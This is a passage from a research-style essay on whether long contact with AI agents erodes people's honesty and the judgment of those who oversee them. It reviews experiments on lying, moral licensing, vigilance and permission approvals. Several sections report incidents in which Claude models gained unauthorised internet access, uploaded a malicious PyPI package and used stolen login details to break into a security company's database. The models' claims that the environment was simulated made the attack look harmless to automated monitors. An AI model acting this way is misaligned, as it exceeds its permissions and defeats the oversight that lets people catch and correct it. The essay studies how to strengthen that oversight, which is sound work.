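Most later evidence shows no general tendency for lies to grow. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined data from 90 papers, in which more than 44,000 people privately rolled a die or tossed a coin and reported the result. In some of these experiments people made up to 60 reports, and the average report did not change with repetition. The average could still have stayed the same if some people lied more over time while others became more honest.

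Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, had 40 people report 90 die rolls each while remembering strings of letters. The average report fell from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second, so if anything people became more honest (p = 0.052). The researchers suspected that the method of payment mattered. They had promised to pay for every roll, whereas Garrett's team paid for one round chosen at random, and people who watch their earnings grow may lose interest in lying for more. But they compared both methods in a second experiment with 46 people, and lying did not change significantly over time under either. The memory task also reduced lying, however, and may have interfered with any escalation.

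Other results suggest that cheating increases over time. *Beyond monetary value* describes an experiment in which people could cheat on a task that involved judging gender. Their cheating rate rose from 27% in the first block to 63% in the last when they earned points, and from 11% to 45% when they earned money.

The type of task might explain some of the disagreement. Someone estimating the pennies in a jar can raise the estimate by a pound at a time, so each lie is only slightly worse than the last. Someone reporting a die roll can't go above six, and claiming a six after rolling a two is plainly false the first time. If the build-up depends on small steps, the goal dial that Köbis and colleagues gave people is more like the jar task than the die task, because a user could turn it slightly further towards profit every week. Nobody seems to have tested what people do with such a dial over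 weeks.

*Is Dishonesty Persistent?* (Belot and van de Ven, 2019) reports that in an experiment by Welsh and others, people cheated more when the reward for cheating had risen gradually than when it had jumped to the same level. Misconduct may also be harder for observers to notice when it grows gradually.

Belot and van de Ven tested whether lying becomes a habit. Students in Amsterdam played sellers who drew a red or green card and told a buyer its color, truthfully or not. With high stakes, the seller earned €30 if the buyer guessed green and nothing if the buyer guessed red. With low stakes, the amounts were €18 and €12. The stakes switched after six to eight rounds.

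Among sellers who began with high stakes, 87% of those holding a red card called it green. When the stakes fell, only 27% did. Sellers who began with low stakes had lied 48% of the time, so a period of frequent lying left the first group, if anything, more honest than the second.

A second experiment suggests a simpler explanation for this than compensation, because sellers whose stakes were low throughout also lied less as time went on. In the second half they lied 49% of the time, compared with 37% for sellers who had come down from high stakes, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.182). Neither experiment found any sign that dishonesty persisted, but Belot and van de Ven point out that a habit may need far longer than eight rounds to form.

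In all these experiments, people told the lies themselves. Habituation requires some initial discomfort that can fade, and delegating to a machine may spare people much of it. A manager who tells an agent to maximise profit might therefore cheat about as much on her first day as on her hundredth, and still feel as bad as ever about lying in person. A manager who types out a dishonest instruction every morning has more discomfort to get used to. This is conjecture, but the interface could affect how cheating changes over time as well as how common it is at first.

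### Good deeds, bad deeds and an audience

Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled experiments in which people did, recalled or imagined one moral or immoral act and then had a chance to do another. The first of their two meta-analyses, with 31,242 people, covered cases where the first act was good. A good deed made people more likely to do something bad afterwards, such as cheat (g = 0.25). It had little effect on later good deeds, except in studies of repeated requests for help, where agreeing to a small favour made people more likely to agree to a larger one.

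This licensing effect may be much smaller than it looks, because researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. One correction for the missing studies brought the estimate down to almost zero, though Ferguson and colleagues warn against treating the corrected figure as the true effect. A large project that repeated the best-known licensing experiment found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original.

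The second meta-analysis, with 14,443 people, is more relevant to moral decline because it covers experiments in which people first did something bad. They then did more good than a control group (g = 0.27). Ferguson and colleagues found no conditions under which a bad act reliably made people behave worse afterward. This is evidence against the simplest slippery slope, in which each wrong makes the next one easier. However, these experiments usually measure only one act and the next, so they can't show what happens after many.

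Licensing may also require an audience. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), another meta-analysis, found a medium-sized effect when people were observed (g = 0.51) and none when they weren't (g = −0.01). If that is right, people are trying to earn moral credit with others more than with themselves. Someone who works alone with an AI agent would then earn little of it unless she saw the agent as an onlooker, though customers in the study by Espartel and colleagues felt much less judged by a chatbot than by an employee. Licensing seems more likely in a busy office, where a recruiter may feel freer to accept a biased shortlist after her colleagues have seen her overrule one.

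### Hundreds of exchanges with a biased AI

Sharot has since studied repeated interaction with an AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sad, but the first 50 participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an AI on those answers, and it exaggerated the bias, choosing "sad" 65% of the time.

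New participants first judged groups of faces without the AI and chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups, and after each answer they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Before seeing the AI's answer, they chose "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of these trials and 61.4% in the last. The AI had hardly affected them in the first block, so a study that stopped there would have found almost no effect.

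People who saw other humans' answers did not become more biased, partly because those humans were less biased than the AI. People also picked up less of the AI's bias when they thought its answers came from a human. Working with an accurate AI improved people's judgement, so repeated contact can also help.

This is the clearest demonstration that an AI's influence on judgement can build up, but participants were judging the average mood of 12 faces. Each question had a correct answer, and nobody gained by getting it wrong. Someone who sees an AI approve hundreds of doubtful expense claims might similarly come to approve more of them herself. Or she might resist, because most people have firmer views about padding expenses than about strangers' moods.

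### A month and a year with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a trial of prolonged use. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voice styles, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

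Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge.

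None of the four outcomes is a moral standard. People can see less of their friends without becoming less honest or less willing to punish a cheat. Contact was also modest for a study of this length, averaging 5.3 minutes a day per participant, or about two and a half hours in total. An office worker could easily spend that long with an AI agent in one morning.

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed people for longer. In 2024 other researchers had assigned 89 adults to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while another 60 used AI as usual. The first group grew more attached to the chatbots, but neither group reported becoming more dependent. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of these people a year later. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI, whether for company, escape, fun or practical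 help, now had more problematic use. The link was mainly due to people who turned to AI to manage their feelings.

Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, at the end, so they can't show that it had grown. They also didn't measure honesty, moral judgement or punishment, and no study of AI use lasting more than four weeks seems to have measured any of them. The two-week follow-ups by Lyu and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues can show how long the effect of brief contact lasts, but not what further contact would add.

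There is some evidence from medicine that AI can change people's work slowly and without their noticing. Suh and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and others, in which immediate improvements in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. But losing skill is different from lowering moral standards, and doctors who rely too much on software may care about their patients as much as ever.

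### Heavy users were different to begin with

In the study by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have caused these differences. Their averages ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28, so the study can't show what an hour a day would do.

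The researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, but this does not account for anything that happened later. For example, someone whose marriage breaks down in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also become lonelier, without the chatbot having caused the loneliness. Suh and colleagues' results likewise suggest that people's reasons for using AI help determine what kind of user they become.

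Because of this bias, a survey that compared heavy users of AI agents with light ones could exaggerate a decline in moral standards or hide it completely. The Zurich coin tosses suggest that heavy users might be less honest before they start using them, whereas Tontrup and Sprigman's dictator game suggests that they might be more prosocial.

Dropouts cause a similar problem late in a long study. Suppose that nine members of a team have a moral standard of 7 and the tenth has a standard of 10. If the tenth resigns because she is unhappy with what the team's AI agents do, the average falls from 7.3 to 7.0 although nobody's standard has changed. Researchers who tested only the remaining staff each year would see a decline.

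A better study could randomly assign people to no contact with an AI agent, ten minutes a day or an hour a day for three months. Everyone, including those who stopped using the agent early, would do the die-roll task at the start, after a week, after each month and a month after the contact ended. Abeler and colleagues found that average reports stay flat when people repeat this kind of task, so a steady rise only in the groups that used the agent would be hard to attribute to repeated testing. The last test would show how much of the rise went away.

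## An overseer's threshold for calling conduct wrong

An overseer is a person responsible for reviewing, approving or stopping what an AI system does. She may read hundreds of records of machine actions in a week, most harmless and some improper, and must decide which to object to. An amoral agent has no conscience, and her judgment partly substitutes for one. That safeguard would weaken if the work gradually raised her threshold for objecting.

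In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

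Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more cases. Most of the transcripts recorded a model's actions and written reasoning. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe.

People had to judge how bad the incidents were, and their judgment changed. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, the company thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and it called their behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with how they should act. It also regretted inferring the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

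The later verdict is harsher, but Anthropic had gathered new evidence in the meantime, for instance by rerunning the models on edited transcripts. A reviewer may object to more conduct because she has learned more about it or because her threshold for objecting is lower, so the harsher verdict doesn't mean that anyone there had become stricter.

### Tolerance and discernment

Psychologists separate these two possibilities with signal detection theory. Suppose a reviewer's impression of how wrong an act is can be written as a number that averages 0 for acceptable acts and 2 for bad ones. Impressions vary, with a standard deviation of 1 for each kind of act, so some acceptable acts look worse than some bad ones.

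The reviewer flags anything that scores above her threshold, which is how bad an act must look before she objects. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell bad acts from acceptable ones, wherever her threshold lies. Here it is 2, the distance between the two averages. The table shows how she does with a threshold of 1, and two ways she could get worse.

| Reviewer | Threshold | Average score of bad acts | Bad acts caught | Acceptable acts flagged |
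|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| More tolerant | 1.5 | 2 | 69% | 7% |
| Less discerning | 1 | 1.5 | 69% | 16% |

A manager who looks only at the catch rate can't tell whether the reviewer has become more tolerant or less discerning, because either change lowers it to 69%. The manager can tell by also checking the number of false alarms. A more tolerant reviewer raises fewer of them because she lets more borderline acts through, whether or not they are wrong, while a less discerning reviewer raises as many as before.

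If H is the share of bad acts she catches and F is the share of acceptable acts she flags, then

- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold = −z(F)

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so that z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. For the more tolerant reviewer, z(H) is 0.5 and z(F) is −1.5, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1.5.

Anthropic tested new automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation made the attack look harmless. A human reviewer who trusted those statements could make the same error of discernment without having grown more tolerant of malicious software.

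We can't tell tolerance, where a reviewer raises her threshold, from numbness, where acts look less wrong to her, even from the false-alarm rate. If exposure makes every act, good or bad, look 0.5 less wrong, a reviewer who keeps her threshold at 1 will catch 69% of bad acts and flag 7% of acceptable ones. A reviewer who sees acts as she did before but raises her threshold to 1.5 will catch and flag the same percentages.

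A higher threshold is not always a moral lapse. A threshold of 1 gives the fewest errors when bad and acceptable acts are equally common. If only one act in ten is bad and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best threshold is 1 + ½ ln 9, or about 2.1, at which the overseer would catch just 46% of bad acts. If missing a bad act is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1 again. But a threshold of 1 would produce nearly 1.5 million false alarms in Anthropic's 9.2 million transcripts, so an overworked reviewer has a reason to raise it that has nothing to do with her morals.

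### When wrongs become rare or common

The number of bad cases people see can change what they count as bad, as Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments, one at a time. Other people had already rated how acceptable the proposals were. Some were harmless, such as asking volunteers to list cities they would like to visit. Some were clearly unethical, such as asking them to lick frozen human faeces. Others were ambiguous, such as giving people a plant that causes itching and telling them the plant relieves itching.

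At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. For half of the students, that share later fell to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals. For the other students, the share stayed at a third, and their judgements of ambiguous proposals did not change.

These students became stricter as wrongs became rare, but the worry is that overseers will become laxer as wrongs become common. Levari and colleagues tested for this reverse effect only with colours. They showed 22 students a series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Students who saw the share of dots from the blue half of the range rise from 6% to 50% became less likely to call the in-between shades blue. If ethical judgement works the same way, an overseer whose agents misbehave more and more often will start to accept borderline acts she used to reject.

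Such a shift could hide a rise in misconduct. Suppose a team with a threshold of 1 reviews 1,000 actions a week, of which 50 are bad. It flags about 193 of the 1,000. A year later, 200 of the 1,000 are bad, but the team's threshold has drifted up to 1.5, so it flags about 192. Misconduct has quadrupled, but the number of weekly flags has barely changed. The size of the drift in this example is hypothetical, and nobody has measured it for machine conduct.

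The students' thresholds may not have moved. Levari and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity and threshold in the usual way, because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a proposal is acceptable. The students may instead have come to see the proposals themselves differently. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* describes two experiments that replicated the colour shift, and another task in which people judged only how similar the colours were, without deciding which counted as blue. The mix of colours affected those judgements too.

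The colour shift occurred even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked them to judge consistently. Also promising $10 to the five most consistent students seems to have reduced the shift without removing it. It is less clear how far this applies to moral judgement at work. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* notes that some other findings suggest the effect depends on social context.

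### Repeated and gradual wrongdoing

A wrong can also seem milder because it is familiar. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people. Participants judged an act less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had read the same description before, and they had weaker negative feelings about it.

Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested the effect of repetition outside the laboratory. For 15 days they texted 607 Americans news headlines, including eight false reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Some of these reports arrived once and others every day. Participants then rated the eight familiar wrongs as less unethical than eight new ones, although they were more inclined to believe the familiar reports. More repetition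 generally made them more lenient.

The effect is small. Fazio told Vanderbilt University (2023) that people became "slightly less outraged". In earlier laboratory studies, the average difference was 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. If that difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, a reviewer who used to catch 84% of bad acts would now catch about 82%.

A bigger difficulty is that Pillai and colleagues compared familiar wrongs with new ones. Participants became more lenient about particular acts they had read about, which doesn't mean they became more lenient about wrongdoing in general. An overseer seldom reads the same record 16 times, but copies of one model may repeat a misstep, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it attacked the same company in four separate runs. The overseer might get used to that misstep while still objecting to others.

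Misconduct can also get worse in steps too small to notice. Anthropic had described milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models before the incidents, so its reviewers may have been at risk of missing such a change. The usual evidence for this risk is Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), in which 76 people approved or rejected estimates of the money in jars of pennies, each holding about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. The other saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to $14. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates, and the published approval rates were 24% after the jump and 52% after the gradual rise.

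Approvers had a small incentive to let the inflation pass. Approving a $14 estimate earned them 56 cents and carried a 10% chance of a $5 penalty, which cost them 50 cents on average. Both groups had the same incentive, so greed can't explain the gap between them. In a second study, 74 people went through a similar procedure and were then paid to make accurate estimates of their own. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump. If these figures are right, the gradual rise partly changed how much money people thought they saw, which is more a loss of discernment than a new tolerance for cheating.

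The figures are no longer reliable. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website about papers written with Gino, that a direct replication of a representative study had not confirmed the original results and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He never had access to the raw data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure that May after allegations of academic misconduct, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). The failed replication matters more here because it tested this effect. The paper is not good evidence that observers overlook gradual misconduct, though they may still do so.

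### People who review harm for a living

Content moderators, who decide which posts an online platform should remove, do work much like that of an AI overseer. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, they often have 10 to 30 seconds to make each decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift. If exposure to wrongdoing makes people tolerant of it, moderators would be an obvious group to study.

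Researchers have mostly studied whether the job harms content moderators, rather than how bad a post must be before they call it wrong. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed a group for 18 months, far longer than any experiment on moral judgement described so far, but it measured their well-being. A platform could learn much more about moderators' thresholds by having new and experienced moderators judge the same posts.

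Moderators and similar workers do report feeling less. *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* is based on interviews with staff who view such material at work. The staff described distress at first, then gradual numbing, after which only new kinds of content provoked a stronger reaction. One investigator would "happily eat sandwiches" while viewing the material. Two people were uneasy about the change, and the discussion turned to whether it might alter their sense of right and wrong.

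An investigator who is no longer upset by evidence of a crime may still consider the crime just as serious. He may classify it as accurately as ever, especially if the law defines the offence, and he may find it easier to think. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares moderators with AI red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful output from a model so that its developer can fix it. It describes numbing as a natural adaptation to such work, and reports advice to keep an emotional distance at work while strengthening protective reactions to distressing events elsewhere.

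Exposure could even make reviewers stricter. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) asked 2,622 Germans and Americans to act as moderators and judge eight invented hateful posts each. Some participants, chosen at random, answered questions about free speech before the task, and the rest answered them afterwards. Those asked afterwards were less tolerant of extreme opinions and less supportive of an uncensored internet. Munzert and colleagues had expected this because judging such posts makes people more aware of the problem.

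The same study found signs of desensitisation, so people can apparently become more numb and stricter at the same time. The effect of seeing eight posts in one sitting may not last through years of moderating, once the problem is familiar. But the study does show that seeing more wrongdoing doesn't always make people more tolerant of it.

### From dots and headlines to AI agents

The case for expecting overseers of AI to grow tolerant has four premises, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

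| Premise | Basis |
|---|---|
| Overseers see many improper acts by AI systems. | Direct evidence for some people who test models. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Serious real incidents are rare. |
| Seeing wrongdoing often weakens people's reaction to it. | Direct evidence for headlines and distressing material. Analogy for machine conduct. |
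| Weaker reactions, or a higher rate of wrongdoing, make people object less. | Direct evidence for repeated descriptions. Analogy with coloured dots for a higher rate. The hate speech experiment points the other way. |
| The change persists at work, despite rules, training and colleagues. | Analogy only. |

The weakest assumption may be that overseers react strongly to begin with. Repetition seems to make people lenient by reducing their anger, and people may feel little anger at an AI in the first place. Participants in *AI-induced indifference* blamed an unfair AI less than an unfair human. An overseer of AI agents might therefore start with a high threshold and keep it. Her leniency would then come from judging an AI rather than from long exposure.

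Whether reviewers become stricter or more lenient may also depend on whether AI systems are improving. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, far less often than Claude Mythos 5. If reviewers respond as Levari's ethics board did, they will become stricter as models get better, and may report that little has improved. They are more likely to become lenient where agents misbehave increasingly often.

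### Written standards, reference cases and recalibration

Knowing about the danger is probably not enough to avoid it. Daniel Gilbert, one of Levari's co-authors, told Medical Xpress (2018) that institutions may need mechanisms to guard against such shifts, and that nobody yet knew what would prevent them. Going by the title of a 2022 paper listed on PhilArchive, Levari later argued that people's habit of comparing cases with the range and frequency of others could explain the shift, and that researchers could use it to eliminate the shift.

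Written standards can make an overseer rely less on her impressions by giving her specific facts to check. If she is told to flag anything reckless, she has to compare an act with whatever else she saw that week, but if she is told to flag every login to a system that the task doesn't name, she can check whether one occurred. Effron's experiments offer some support, because the repetition effect disappeared when he told people to base their judgements on reason and not emotion. Telling the students in the dot experiment to be consistent didn't work, but they had no definition of blue to apply.

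A rule works only if the overseer has the facts it requires. None of the instructions in Anthropic's tests stated which systems the models were allowed to attack, so a reviewer applying the login rule would have had no list to check. Rules also can't anticipate every kind of misconduct, so overseers will still have to judge some conduct by how it looks.

An organisation can use fixed reference cases to check whether its reviewers' threshold has moved. A panel first classifies a few hundred past actions as acceptable or improper, and the organisation then mixes some of them into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which they are. By comparing the reviewers' decisions with the panel's, it can calculate how often they catch improper actions and how often they flag acceptable ones. The two rates together help it distinguish reviewers who are more tolerant from those who are worse at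 telling improper actions from acceptable ones. Ordinary work rarely allows this, since nobody knows how many improper actions the reviewers missed.

The test needs many cases. If a reviewer judges 100 acceptable cases in January and another 100 in June, a fall in false alarms from 16% to 7% is only about twice its standard error. An organisation would do better to combine the results of a whole team. It should also use different cases of about equal severity each time, because a reviewer who sees the same case repeatedly may remember the answer, and Effron's results suggest that the act will seem milder to her each time.

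Recalibration means bringing reviewers back to the agreed standard. For example, they could judge cases on their own, compare their answers with the panel's and discuss the differences. It may have to be frequent, because the students' idea of an unethical proposal changed within a single sitting. Organisations could also add known bad cases to the queue to keep the overall share of bad cases steady, which would remove the cause of the shift that Levari and colleagues found. These measures are reasonable guesses, but someone still needs to test whether they keep overseers' judgements of AI agents stable.

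Recalibration also depends on the panel being right. If Anthropic had used its July interpretation of the incidents as a reference answer, a session in September would have taught reviewers to excuse conduct that the company by then called misaligned. The panel has to reopen its answers when it gets new evidence and record why it changed them, so that no one mistakes a correction for drift.

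## An overseer's attention and sense of responsibility

A reviewer can let misconduct through without lowering her moral standards. She may approve a malicious act because she didn't read the record of it, or she may read the record, think the act wrong, and leave it for somebody else to stop. Psychologists studied such failures in radar operators, radiologists and pilots long before there were AI agents to supervise.

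### Radar screens, suitcases and autopilots

People become less likely to notice occasional signals the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study the problem in 1943, when radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. In his best-known experiment, from 1948, people watched a clock hand that moved in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three half hours.

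People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, volunteers searching artificial images of luggage missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did. The effect also occurs in experts. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe mixed 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where half the images showed cancer.

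By contrast, the students on Levari's ethics board became stricter as unethical proposals became rare, but they only had to judge one short proposal at a time. Someone searching a suitcase has to find the object first, and may stop looking too soon. The record of an AI agent's work can run to thousands of lines, so a reviewer has to search as well as judge. If misconduct is rare, she might miss a larger share of it while judging the acts she does notice more strictly.

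Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes failed to deal with a fault. People caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or its lack of alerts, instead of looking for other evidence. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran in 1999, students with a mostly reliable computer aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without the aid noticed 97% of them. When the aid made a recommendation that the other instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

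These older results concern simple displays and single-purpose machines, so they give reasons to expect trouble from AI agents but don't show how much.

### Clicking "allow"

Many coding agents ask their user for permission before they run a command. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything, though they may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently.

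Users' own reports are more informative. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a study of 16 people in which only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust in the agent.

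Users also cannot judge some requests from what they see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The paper examines 290 reports of trouble, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking.

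Approval also changes with experience. Anthropic's usage figures, republished in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), show that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may be supervising differently rather than becoming complacent, since someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. Some may also have changed a default setting they never liked. The figures don't measure whether people who watch and interrupt catch more misconduct than people who approve each step.

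### Planted dangers

To measure how much reviewers miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is to be expected from the vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect, but the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. People guarding a real customer database might look harder. Part of the decline could also come from a change in who was reviewing, if people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner and so make up more of the late reviewers. Anthropic also had an interest in finding that people do badly, because it was arguing for replacing these requests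 with an automatic check. Even so, more than six in seven people whose job was to approve or refuse a clearly dangerous command approved it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time.

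Approving an unrequested action is sometimes reasonable. About 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. It is harder to explain why 35% let it read private messages, though the messages were fictional.

Programmers also miss many of an agent's mistakes, even when their task is to deliver working code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

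After participants saw their results halfway through, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may also have helped. A visible failure seems to have made people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single faultless task came in between, though the second figure comes from just six people. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

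Missing a programming defect isn't evidence about a person's morals, because a defect is not misconduct. If people in the study overlooked this much when no moral judgement was involved, an organisation whose reviewers miss improper acts can't assume that the reviewers have come to tolerate such acts.

### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether an act was improper should say so and pass the case to someone who can. AI advice may make her less likely to do that. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong.

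In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money depended on the answers, people without AI advice answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. Some participants with AI advice must have missed questions they would have answered correctly without it.

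One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, access to AI advice raised their average confidence from 38 to 74. Without these payments, it rose more, from 30 to 76.

Payment made people seek the advice less often and answer more accurately. When reminded of the stakes before every question, people with access to the model declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, compared with 41% among paid participants without access. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on the screen automatically.

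Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. Someone whose chatbot has been right about most things has some reason to believe it about a film. It is unclear whether people would give up their doubts as readily with a system they knew to be unreliable. The narrower lesson for oversight is that a reviewer may drop her doubts when an agent confidently reports that it stayed within its permissions, and that her own confidence is a poor guide to whether she should.

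### When somebody else could act

An overseer may also pay attention but not feel that the outcome is up to her. People are less likely to help in an emergency when others could help too. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) tested whether an artificial partner has a similar effect. Participants had to press a key to stop a growing circle before it turned red. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if nobody stopped it. In some rounds they worked alone, and in others with "Bobby", a program with a smiling face that could also stop the circle.

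The analysis covered rounds in which participants had stopped the circle themselves, yet they felt less in control of the outcome when Bobby could have acted. In the first experiment, with 123 people, their average rating was 63 out of 100 with Bobby and 69 alone. In the second, with 102 people, it was 62 when Bobby could act and 72 alone. When Bobby could only watch, it was 70, so Bobby's mere presence made little difference.

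A second measure gave the opposite result. People tend to perceive the time between a deliberate act and its effect as shorter than it is, and some psychologists think this shows that the mind has closely linked the two. Participants held down a key for as long as they thought had passed between stopping the circle and seeing it change colour. In the first experiment, they held it for 91% of the true time with Bobby and 98% alone. Le and colleagues conclude that people tracked their own actions more closely with Bobby while consciously feeling less in control. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, calls the second measure "unconscious brain activity", but the researchers did not record brain activity. The statistical support for the difference in time estimates was weak, and psychologists disagree about what such estimates measure.

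Feeling in control is not quite the same as feeling responsible, and the researchers didn't ask whether participants felt responsible for the lost points. The effect may also not be specific to machines. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis from the same university, found that people felt less control with any partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robot or a computer. Oversight may therefore be most at risk when several people and automatic monitors check the same agent, because each reviewer knows that another person or monitor could catch what she lets through.

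### Telling these failures from lower standards

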